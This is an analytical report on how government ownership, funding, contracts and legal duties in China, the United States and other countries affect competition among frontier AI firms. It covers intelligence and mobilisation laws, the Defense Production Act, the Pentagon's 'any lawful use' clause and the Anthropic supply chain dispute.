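# How State Ties and Military Obligations of AI Firms Affect Frontier Competition

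## What state ties and military duties are, and what firms compete over

Frontier AI firms train general-purpose AI models that are at or near the highest capability available at the time. Nearly all of these firms are American or Chinese, and both governments want the models for their armed forces. China has more legal power over its firms. Its 2017 intelligence law obliges every organisation to assist the intelligence services, and in the same year the Communist Party gave national priority to military-civil fusion, the policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology. The American military mostly has to buy what it wants. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a dissertation on defence purchasing, treats the problem as how to attract firms through contracts.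 If China can compel its AI firms to serve the military while the United States must persuade its own, does either country gain an advantage at the frontier?

The contrast is not absolute. CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* reports that in February 2026 American officials considered using the Defense Production Act to force one AI company to accept the military's terms. Much of Beijing's involvement with its own firms takes the form of money rather than orders.

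The main American firms are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names seven leading Chinese developers. Alibaba (e-commerce and cloud computing), ByteDance (social media) and Tencent (messaging and games) build AI into platforms they already run. DeepSeek is a hedge fund's research project. Moonshot and Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhipu and MiniMax recently listed their shares in Hong Kong.

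### Five kinds of state tie

A state tie is any lasting link between a firm and its government. It can be ownership, funding, a contract, a legal duty, or the government's power to permit or stop the firm's business.

The Chinese state owns little of the country's leading AI companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, collected shareholdings for the 15 companies that the science ministry has named "AI National Champions". The average state stake was 6.17% in December 2024. The stake was zero at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, and 41.6% at Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. (The paper's text counts three firms with state equity, but its figures show five.) Even a minority stake can bring influence. At the speech-recognition company iFlytek, where the state stake is 13.25%, state-owned China Mobile has a director on the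 board and a nominee on a committee that advises on major investments and research priorities. Some state bodies hold "golden shares", often about 1% of a company, which give them a veto over certain decisions. A state internet fund has also bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, so a parent company with no state stake may still have a state shareholder in its subsidiaries.

A state can fund a firm without taking shares in it. Chinese local governments offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants, and the state also runs a large venture capital system. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) put the average at 238 new government funds a year between 2013 and 2018, before Beijing directed the system toward AI. The search company Baidu has no state shareholder in its parent company, but Cheng and Lim count it among the champions that receive state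 investment and regulatory help.

OpenAI has a contract tie. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) made awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of competition between states over powerful AI, cites the awards as a sign of military interest, though the firms may receive less than the ceiling. The wording of such contracts can matter more than the sum. The Pentagon later asked all four firms for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for any legal purpose without further limits set by the supplier. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed and Anthropic did not, as the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, recounted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The four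 firms therefore ended up with different ties, even though they are in the same country and under the same laws.

A military duty is a legal or contractual obligation to supply, assist or not obstruct a country's armed forces or intelligence services. DeepSeek has one by law, as does every other Chinese organisation. It is unclear how much this duty adds for DeepSeek, because the company publishes its models' parameters as open weights, which anyone can download and run without its help. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can therefore use the published models without asking. The duty would matter for unreleased models, user data and engineers' time, which DeepSeek does not share publicly.

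Governments can also permit or forbid what firms do. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The US government has the same kind of power. According to guests on the ChinaTalk podcast, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter in June 2026 restricting its Claude Fable 5 model, which then became unavailable. Firms also try to influence these decisions. Singer and Sheehan recount how Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied against a very strict Chinese draft rule on generative AI in 2023, and the final version was softer.

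This list of five is coarse, but it fits both countries. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) sorts Chinese industrial policy alone into five channels and 18 instruments. In practice, firms have several ties at once, and the same ties can both help and hurt them. Zhipu earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises, but according to CNAS, its closeness to the government was also enough to put it on the US Commerce Department's Entity List in January 2025. Foreign organisations on that list may receive American goods and technology only under licence.

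### What firms compete over

A firm's competitive position is its standing against rivals in model capability, computing power ("compute"), capital, staff, customers and access to markets. CNAS distinguishes three aspects of capability: what a model knows and can reason out, how useful it is in real work, and how efficiently it trains and runs. Compute means the specialised chips that firms need to train a model and then to serve its users. Capital pays for the chips. Market access is permission to buy and sell, which military links can directly restrict. Asia Times reported that in 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", a step meant to keep them out of US defence contracts. Data and energy also matter, mostly through their effects on capability and compute.

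Firms may value these six things differently. Lohn (2026), testifying to a US congressional commission on China, said American companies pursue the most capable system regardless of cost, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption by giving away models that are good enough for many uses. If so, a state tie that slowed research but opened markets would on balance hurt OpenAI but might help Alibaba. CNAS thinks this contrast is exaggerated, since Chinese developers also build large flagship models and DeepSeek's chief executive says the company's aim is artificial general intelligence.

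Countries compete over different things than firms do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the US and China, divides the competition between countries into four fronts: which country has the most capable models, which adopts them best at home, which supplies the rest of the world, and which stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. The list doesn't include a firm's profits or staff. For example, when a PLA unit downloads a DeepSeek model, China gains a capability, but DeepSeek makes no sale and faces a higher risk of foreign sanctions.

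The American case is the opposite. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from national security systems. Anthropic lost military business that its rivals could pick up, and that shift alone does not leave the country worse off. But the country also loses if the military cannot find an adequate replacement, and in October 2026 *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the military had found one.

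### Three positions

Many people in the American security debate think a state gains an advantage when it can compel firms to help its military. CNAS states that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse when the party asks, though "practical friction" slows military adoption. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), another Washington think tank, expects military-civil fusion to quickly turn any private innovation into weapons. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, a Taiwanese defence analyst quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, says non-democracies have an "asymmetric advantage" in military AI because their leaders feel no pressure to observe ethical limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that even with AI systems at parity, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses.

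Most of this is about armies. Hsieh and Amodei ask who will field better weapons, and a country could win that contest even if its firms trail at the frontier. FDD does predict a commercial advantage for Chinese firms, but attributes it to non-market practices and mass adoption of AI. The closest argument at the level of the firm is in a RAND paper, summarised in RAND's *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025), which predicts that state support will help Chinese companies compete despite some waste. That prediction is about funding, and leaves open whether a duty to serve the military helps a firm build a better model.

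Some researchers doubt even the military half of the claim. Kania (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, called military-civil fusion a critical enabler but thought it unlikely to achieve the seamless integration the party wants. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, goes further. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he previews research in which China lags well behind the United States in efficiently sharing technologies, facilities and personnel between industry and the military.

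People who see state ties as a burden usually start with talent and trust. A Taiwanese writer who goes by "Future Lin", also translated by ChinaTalk, argued after the Anthropic dispute that American technology companies owed part of their lead to a limit on government, which could buy from them but could not make unlimited demands. Lin believes that this limit drew researchers from abroad and that Washington has now damaged it. This is opinion, and Lin gives no count of researchers who stayed away. Cheng and Lim make a better-supported version of the argument about China. They think Beijing keeps its stakes low on purpose, so that firms can decide quickly, raise private capital and escape sanctions abroad. If they are right about the motive, the Chinese government itself sees heavy state ownership as a handicap in AI.

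The remaining position is that ties matter little compared with compute, capital and algorithms. Anthropic puts this most bluntly, saying that talent, data and algorithmic advances all matter but each is "irrelevant" without enough compute. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but according to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls on chips.

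Compute is also hard to separate from state ties as a cause. Anthropic itself attributes the American lead in compute to the inventiveness of companies in democracies and to the export controls of three administrations. Those controls are government action, aimed at firms because of the government they answer to. How much the controls have mattered is disputed. Singer and Sheehan judged that the first round, in 2022, had a modest effect because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

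### Why cause is hard to establish

Choosing between these positions requires knowing how a firm would have fared without its tie, which nobody can observe. Comparing Chinese firms with American ones is a poor substitute because of confounders, causes other than state ties that could explain the difference. The most obvious is access to chips. Another is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. An Anthropic speaker at Stanford FSI's event *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* put the American lead at six to nine months and thought it would be about 18 months without distillation. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that several other factors are at least as important as distillation, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. With so many causes, one can infer almost nothing about state ties from the size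 of the gap.

Reverse causation is also possible. If a government buys from the best firms, its contracts will seem to help those firms even if the contracts have no effect.

No government would impose a military duty on a randomly chosen half of the leading firms, so researchers can't run the controlled trial that would deal with both problems. With only about a dozen such firms, the result would be mostly noise anyway. China's intelligence law also covers every organisation in the country, so there is no exempt Chinese firm to compare with.

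Researchers can use a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one firm's situation and allows a before-and-after comparison with others. Anthropic's exclusion in 2026 is an appealing but flawed example, in which one firm lost its Pentagon business and three rivals in the same country did not. Anthropic chose to refuse, so it may differ from the others in ways that also affect its sales. The exclusion also affected the rivals. If a $100 million contract moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, the gap between the two firms grows by $200 million, twice what Anthropic lost.

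Spillovers, which are benefits from state-funded work that carry over into a firm's commercial products or to other firms, cause a similar problem. If a company hardens its model for classified networks and then sells the hardened version to banks, the military contract was worth more than its price. If rivals copy the technique, they gain too, and comparing the contractor with them will understate the contract's benefits.

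The available evidence is of eight kinds, and a source can be excellent for establishing facts but nearly useless for establishing cause. For example, Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, has used Chinese procurement records to show that state-owned enterprises lead in AI-related defence contracts and that "nontraditional vendors", suppliers that do not report state ownership, also play a substantial part. But contract notices cannot show whether selling to the PLA made any of those vendors better at AI.

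| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Strength on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts and contracts | What a government may demand | How often it does so, and at what cost to the firm | Weak |
| Theory | The steps by which a tie could help or hurt | The size of the effect, sometimes even its direction | Weak |
| Statistical studies | Average effects across many firms | The best cover defence research or narrower AI such as face recognition | Strongest, but for neighbouring cases |
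| Procurement records | Who sold what to which military | Secret purchases; effects on the seller | Weak |
| Disputes and interventions | What changed for one firm, and when | Few cases, with much else changing at once | Moderate |
| Market reactions | What investors, customers and foreign governments did | Investors can misjudge; many firms have no public share price | Moderate for short-run effects |
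| Surveys and staff protests | What people think of military work | Few who object go on to resign | Weak |
| Comparisons of firms and countries | Who is ahead, and by how much | Confounders | Weak |

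## What laws and contracts require of AI firms in each country

Legal texts show what a government can demand from a company but not how often it does so. The frequency is especially hard to determine for AI firms because many of the relevant orders would be secret. A Chinese company that helps the intelligence services must protect the secrets it learns. An American company must keep a foreign-surveillance directive secret, and a British company must do the same with a notice requiring it to change its systems. The lack of publicly known orders to AI firms is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

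### China's statutes

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" "in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation" from them. These agencies include military intelligence, so the PLA can use the law too. The latest amendment that China Justice Observer (2020) lists, from April 2018, kept the power to require help.

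The duty concerns intelligence work, not military work in general. Articles 7 and 14 would clearly be relevant if a PLA intelligence unit asked DeepSeek for chat logs, or for an engineer to help sort intercepted messages, but they would be an odd basis for ordering DeepSeek to write targeting software for a missile brigade.

The National People's Congress' *Law of China on National Defense*, revised in December 2020 with effect from 1 January 2021, is the basic text for military work. Article 7 provides, in the official English text, that enterprises, like every other kind of organisation, "shall support and participate" in national defence in accordance with the law. Article 11 makes those who refuse their defence duties legally liable. These principles are broad, and a company would have to look in other laws for specific tasks and penalties. The state mobilises when the country's sovereignty,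 unity, territory, security or "development interests" come under threat (article 47), and it can then requisition property and pay compensation (article 51).

The National Defense Mobilization Law is more concrete. Under the 2010 version, according to the Library of Congress (2010), a mobilisation committee could issue directives to businesses once the legislature's standing committee had decided on mobilisation and the president had started it. Organisations also had to accept the requisition of their property. On 28 August 2026 the standing committee adopted a revision of 82 articles, which took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) quotes a new provision that the state "promotes the application of advanced technologies in national defense mobilization". Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society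 for Wartime Crisis* reports that the revision adds a power of expropriation. In Chinese law, expropriation means the state takes ownership of property, whereas requisition means it uses the property temporarily.

Some of the duties apply in peacetime. Article 9 of the National People's Congress' April 2026 draft, *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), requires organisations to complete preparations in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once the state orders mobilisation. According to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), Article 60 of the final version obliges companies in listed sectors, including telecommunications and network security, to provide defence services and to train for them in peacetime. The list does not name AI development, and Alibaba and Tencent, which run large cloud businesses, would be easier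 to fit under it than DeepSeek. Article 29 of the final version requires companies to build military requirements into any product that appears on an official catalogue. Depending on what officials put in the catalogue, this could affect AI greatly or not at all.

Datenna also claims that article 7 of the revised law, on data, gives the state authority over relevant data from any Chinese entity and removes "any meaningful legal firewall" between companies and the military. This seems too strong. In the April draft, article 7 was a single sentence providing for a data-service system suited to mobilisation, without specifying who must hand over which data. The final article is probably longer, since Datenna quotes a phrase missing from the draft, but officials told China Daily that supporting regulations are still to come. Datenna also has a commercial interest in making the law look alarming,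 because it sells screening of Chinese business partners.

Military-civil fusion is a party policy rather than a statute, and officials pursue it through plans, funding and procurement. Datenna describes it as having been "scattered policies rather than unified national statute" and thinks the 2026 revision turns several of its principles into law. A Chinese AI company that does not bid for a PLA contract in peacetime is therefore not breaking a fusion statute, though it may annoy officials whose goodwill it needs.

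Outside a crisis, the most likely government demand on a Chinese AI firm is for data or technical help. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires network operators to give the same agencies technical support. Amendments in force since January 2026 kept that duty and added a provision on AI development.

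### Can a Chinese company refuse?

Much of the argument about this began with the telecoms company Huawei, which in 2018 gave American regulators a declaration by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers argued that no Chinese law authorises the state to make a manufacturer plant backdoors in its equipment, and that the security laws do not bind Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that they should have asked whether anything would stop the Chinese state from getting its way, and that the wording of a statute would not.

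The wording gives some support to the narrow reading. Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with the law", and article 14 only "necessary" help. Article 8 protects the lawful rights and interests of organisations, and article 27 allows them to report agencies that exceed their powers. Article 28 provides for warnings, up to 15 days' detention and criminal prosecution for people who obstruct intelligence work, but a company could argue that declining a request is not obstruction. Article 11 also describes the agencies' task as gathering information about foreign-linked activity that endangers China, which sounds defensive.

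People who read the law broadly answer that these limits are too vague to restrain anyone. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw a shift from defence to offence. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, notes that an earlier draft listed the kinds of body that had to help, including companies, while the final law has only "organisations". She takes this as a deliberate choice to leave nobody out. She also shows how broadly "endangering national security" can be interpreted. Related rules cover fabricating or distorting facts in ways that could harm state security, and Chinese officials have applied that description to foreign accounts of the country's human rights record.

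The qualifier "in accordance with the law" also limits less than it appears to. If article 14 itself authorises a request, a company that complies is acting in accordance with the law, so the qualifier excludes nothing. It would matter more if courts enforced it, but China's Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and complaints under article 27 go to the authorities.

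A narrow reading of article 7 of the 2017 intelligence law is reasonable on the wording alone, but it probably wouldn't help a company much. Carlsson thinks companies find it hard to refuse because of basic power relations and custom rather than any statute, and that the law mostly confirmed what was already happening. Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyses Chinese law at Yale, similarly argues that people abroad attach too much importance to article 7, because the state's ability to get cooperation never depended on it. Beijing's treatment of Ant Group showed what officials can do to a company without any intelligence law. Chinese firms do sometimes resist, as Baidu did when it lobbied over the public draft of the 2023 rules for generative AI, but that is much safer than refusing a request from state security.

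If Carlsson and Daum are right, Beijing could get nearly as much from DeepSeek or Alibaba without the intelligence law. The law would then affect the firms' competitive position mostly through how foreigners react to it.

There is a separate disagreement about reach. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, treats article 7 as binding "all Chinese everywhere". The text isn't that explicit. Article 10 allows the agencies to work "at home and abroad", which is about where the agencies operate and not about where companies owe them help. Carlsson distinguishes several cases:

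- A foreign company's operation inside China has to comply, but its parent abroad does not.
- A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary probably does have to comply, because Chinese law generally assigns a company the nationality of its parent.
- Chinese citizens owe the duty wherever they live.

The conclusion about subsidiaries is an interpretation, and Zhong Lun's lawyers rejected it. But in practice a parent can instruct its subsidiary, so an order to Alibaba in Hangzhou could reach data in an Alibaba data centre in Frankfurt whether or not the intelligence law applies in Germany, although German law might forbid the transfer. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warns that Chinese law may also compel Chinese nationals who work for US firms in China to assist intelligence efforts.

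### The United States: priority orders

No American statute puts a general duty on companies to help the armed forces or intelligence services. The government instead has narrower tools, some of which cost a company money if it refuses but do not force it to help.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to imposing a duty on US AI firms. It lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other work. The company gets paid, and the Act protects it from claims by customers whose orders it delays as a result. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

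These orders work well for deciding whose work comes first, but it is unclear whether they can also set the terms of sale. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the February 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, never carried out the threat, so no court had to rule on it.

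The government would have two decent arguments. First, the Act is broadly worded. Besides priority orders, it allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Second, the restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude were purely contractual, so removing them would not change the product itself. According to the district court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

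Anthropic could reply that Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. The court found that Anthropic's military usage policy had always contained the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic could therefore argue that the policy is an established term and that it has never offered an unrestricted Claude.

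The government's position is strongest when it wants more of an existing model on existing terms, and weaker when it wants new terms. An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests would be hardest to defend, since it would require a new product and invite a free-speech challenge.

The one example of the Defense Production Act applying to AI developers concerned information. In early 2024, the Biden administration used it to make developers of the most powerful systems report safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

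### The "any lawful use" clause

The Pentagon can set terms in an ordinary contract without invoking emergency powers. On 9 January 2026, a memorandum from Hegseth ordered officials to include the "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The memorandum binds Pentagon staff, so a company is bound by the provision only if it signs a contract containing it.

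How much a company gives up by signing depends on what the law allows. Anthropic argued in the negotiations that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. If an agency can legally buy location data on millions of Americans and have a model build profiles from it, the clause would permit that use, and the supplier could not call it a breach of contract.

A model may refuse a lawful request even under a contract that permits "any lawful use", because developers train models to decline some requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Whether the clause obliges a supplier to train such refusals out of a model would depend on the rest of the contract. Doing so could be a bigger commitment for a developer than the change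 in permitted uses, because it takes engineers' time and may require a separate version of the model.

### Two supply chain statutes

A company can refuse the clause, but the government may then be able to exclude it from more than that contract. Two statutes allow this, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026. A district court struck down one of the resulting designations in August, and an appeals court upheld the other in September.

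The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military systems through a global supply chain. It covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and control, or weapons, and applies only to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, make a written determination and notify Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. A supplier can challenge the decision in federal district court.

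The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both the Pentagon and the heads of civilian agencies can use it, and it covers a wider range of information technology. Its definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person", while section 3252 refers to "an adversary". The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but an agency can shorten that process for urgent national security reasons. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review the decision, and the company has 60 days to request review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Under both statutes, the agency must find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

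The D.C. Circuit held that section 4713 can apply to a supplier with no hostile intent. The statute covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that to manipulate can simply mean to control skilfully, so the supplier's motive is irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the list as describing deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes the same complaint. CCIA's alarm is unsurprising, since it is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson seems right about the consequence. In October,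 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

If the ruling stands, the government can use section 4713 to punish companies for openly disagreeing over contract terms, but the section does not require them to supply anything. A company that has never sold to the government, directly or through a contractor, has little to lose. Companies that already sell to several agencies and want to keep some limits are the most exposed.

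The penalty is narrower than Hegseth announced in February, when he said that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The district court found that section 3252 does not authorise such a ban, and government lawyers retreated from it during the case. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), the government lawyers conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial and non-Pentagon work. They also conceded that, under the section 3252 designation, contractors could use it on a general licence to write software for a national security system.

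### American demands for data

American law is closest to China's on access to data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether a US warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. The government still needs a warrant or other legal process, and to get the contents of messages it must generally convince a judge that there is probable cause. An AI company that stores customers' conversations would have to hand them over on the same basis. OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it gets from governments.

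Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to direct communications providers to help collect foreign intelligence from non-Americans abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules each year, but not individual targets. Providers must supply the information, facilities or assistance needed, and the government pays them. They can contest a directive in secret proceedings before the same court. Yahoo did so under a predecessor law and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

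In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which makes the definition easier to apply to AI companies. That version was set to expire in April 2026 unless renewed, although collection the court had already approved could continue until the end of its one-year approval.

For a German company choosing between OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud, the US and Chinese legal systems are therefore more alike than American officials tend to suggest. Either government could secretly obtain the company's data from the provider. The important difference is that OpenAI could challenge the order in an independent court, as Yahoo did. Section 702 and the CLOUD Act also cannot make OpenAI build something for the military, because they concern data.

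### France, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates

France has stronger formal power over its AI companies than the United States does. Its military planning law of August 2023 rewrote the rules on requisition. The government can requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree when the country faces a serious threat or has to meet its international defence commitments. Refusal is a criminal offence, and those affected get compensation and can go to the administrative courts. The law also lets the state make companies give priority to military orders.

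France can legally compel Mistral, its leading AI developer, to work for the state, but it has not needed to. Mistral is a willing contractor, much like OpenAI. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed services and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, running on infrastructure under French control.

The United Kingdom has no close equivalent of the Defense Production Act. In an emergency, ministers can make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 that allow them to requisition property, but these lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which matters more from day to day, lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, order a communications company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data. Apple reportedly received such an order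 in January 2025, and it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users the next month. Such an order could in principle apply to a chatbot provider. Google DeepMind, the best-known AI developer in London, is also subject to American law because its parent company is American.

In the United Arab Emirates, the state's power over AI firms comes mainly from ownership. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council. The chairman of G42, the country's main AI company, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the national security adviser and the president's brother. Because the government can direct a company as its owner or chairman, it has little need for statutory orders, and the country's laws are a poor guide to what its AI firms have to do.

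### Duties by country

| Country and instrument | Duty | Penalty for refusal | Court review | Known use against an AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: intelligence law | Assist intelligence work | Warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution, for "obstruction" | Very limited; complaints go to the authorities | None public |
| China: defence and mobilisation laws | Support defence; prepare in peacetime; accept tasks and requisition once mobilised | Legal liability under various laws | Very limited | None public |
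| China: data and cybersecurity laws | Hand over data; give technical support | Fines, including 50,000–500,000 yuan for withholding data | Limited in security cases | None public |
| US: Defense Production Act | Accept and prioritise defence orders | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Yes | Safety reporting in 2024; threat to Anthropic in 2026 |
| US: "any lawful use" clause | Allow all legal uses, if the firm signs | Loss of the contract | Contract disputes | Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed; Anthropic refused |
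| US: supply chain statutes | None to supply | Exclusion from covered procurement | District court (3252); D.C. Circuit only (4713) | Anthropic, under both |
| US: CLOUD Act and section 702 | Hand over data; assist surveillance | Contempt of court, including fines | Yes, in secret for section 702 | Data requests to OpenAI; any section 702 directives are secret |
| France: 2023 planning law | Accept requisition in a serious threat; prioritise military orders | Criminal penalties | Administrative courts | None public; Mistral works under contract |
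| UK: Investigatory Powers Act | Maintain the ability to hand over data | Court order to comply | Judicial commissioner approves; company can seek review | None public |
| UAE: state ownership and control | Follow the owner's instructions | Replacement of managers | Little practical role | Not visible from outside |

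## Theories of how state ties help or hurt a firm

A legal duty affects a firm's competitive position only if it changes something the firm competes for, such as revenue, chips, staff or permission to sell. This could happen in at least nine ways, four of which would help the firm. A plausible case is easy to make for each one, so it is worth asking what evidence would count against it.

### How a tie can help

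The simplest benefit of state ties is assured demand: a government that commits to buying for several years gives a firm steady income, which it can borrow against or use to hire. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* found that commercial AI firms see the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. But the contracts have to be large enough to matter. According to Shi (2025), in *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'*, an opinion piece on China Daily's website, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had awarded roughly $1.2 billion to over 320 startups by September 2022. That averages under $4 million each, which might keep a startup alive but wouldn't pay for a frontier training run. If firms with state contracts invested no more than similar firms without them, that would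 suggest assured demand has little effect on investment.

Access to state data could be worth more to a firm than state money. A company that wins a contract to analyse police camera footage can train on images that no rival has, then put the improved software into its commercial products. Economists have looked for such spillovers among Chinese face recognition firms. The mechanism looks weaker for language models. Cheng and Lim found that Chinese contracts and regulations tightly control what firms may do with government data, and that firms often use synthetic, public or proprietary data instead. Alan Hickey wrote in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a paper on the military uses of general-purpose models, that developers were running out of new internet text. That would make state archives more valuable, although Hickey also expected synthetic data to fill the gap. If state data does give a contractor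 an edge, its commercial models should beat those of other firms on tasks close to that data.

Governments can also make capital and compute cheaper. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) describes a type of economy in which national banks lend to favoured firms at preferential rates. A rate two percentage points lower on $10 billion of borrowing for data centres saves $200 million a year, equal to the ceiling of one of the Pentagon's awards to OpenAI and its rivals. The saving matters only if money is what limits the firm. A Chinese developer that can't get a licence for the best American chips may have more credit than it can usefully spend. It would therefore help to know whether subsidised firms end up with more computing power than unsubsidised firms in the same country, not just more money.

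Finally, a firm may get political protection if officials think its success matters for national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that OpenAI argued AI rules made by U.S. states could "undermine" national security, and that Google asked for federal law to override them. An override would help Anthropic as much as OpenAI, so it would strengthen American firms against foreign rivals but not against each other. A military tie would protect one firm in particular only if regulators treated military suppliers more leniently than other developers.

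This kind of protection may also make it easier for the state to claim control. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) surveys Chinese commentary on the Pentagon dispute. Several commentators argued that a company that calls its technology vital to national security strengthens the state's claim to control it, and that Anthropic's own rhetoric had hurt it. They are probably partly right, but OpenAI and Google used similar language, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms seems to have mattered more.

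### How a tie can hurt

Foreign customers may fear that a firm will pass their data to its government, or cut them off if its government orders it to. The fear of being cut off became more concrete in 2026, when a brief shutoff of leading American models made Europe more interested in having its own AI, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). But customers who distrust a firm may still buy from it. If foreign sales grew as fast at firms with strong military ties as at comparable firms without them, that would suggest distrust has little effect on what customers buy.

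Sanctions can do more damage than distrust because they can take away a firm's inputs as well as its customers. A Chinese developer on the Entity List can run short of American chips even if its own customers like it. Kot argues that foreign officials find a firm more threatening the more often it has supplied military users. If so, we would expect Washington to restrict PLA suppliers sooner or more severely than similar Chinese firms that have never sold to the PLA. If it restricts both alike, a firm faces no extra penalty for an individual military sale.

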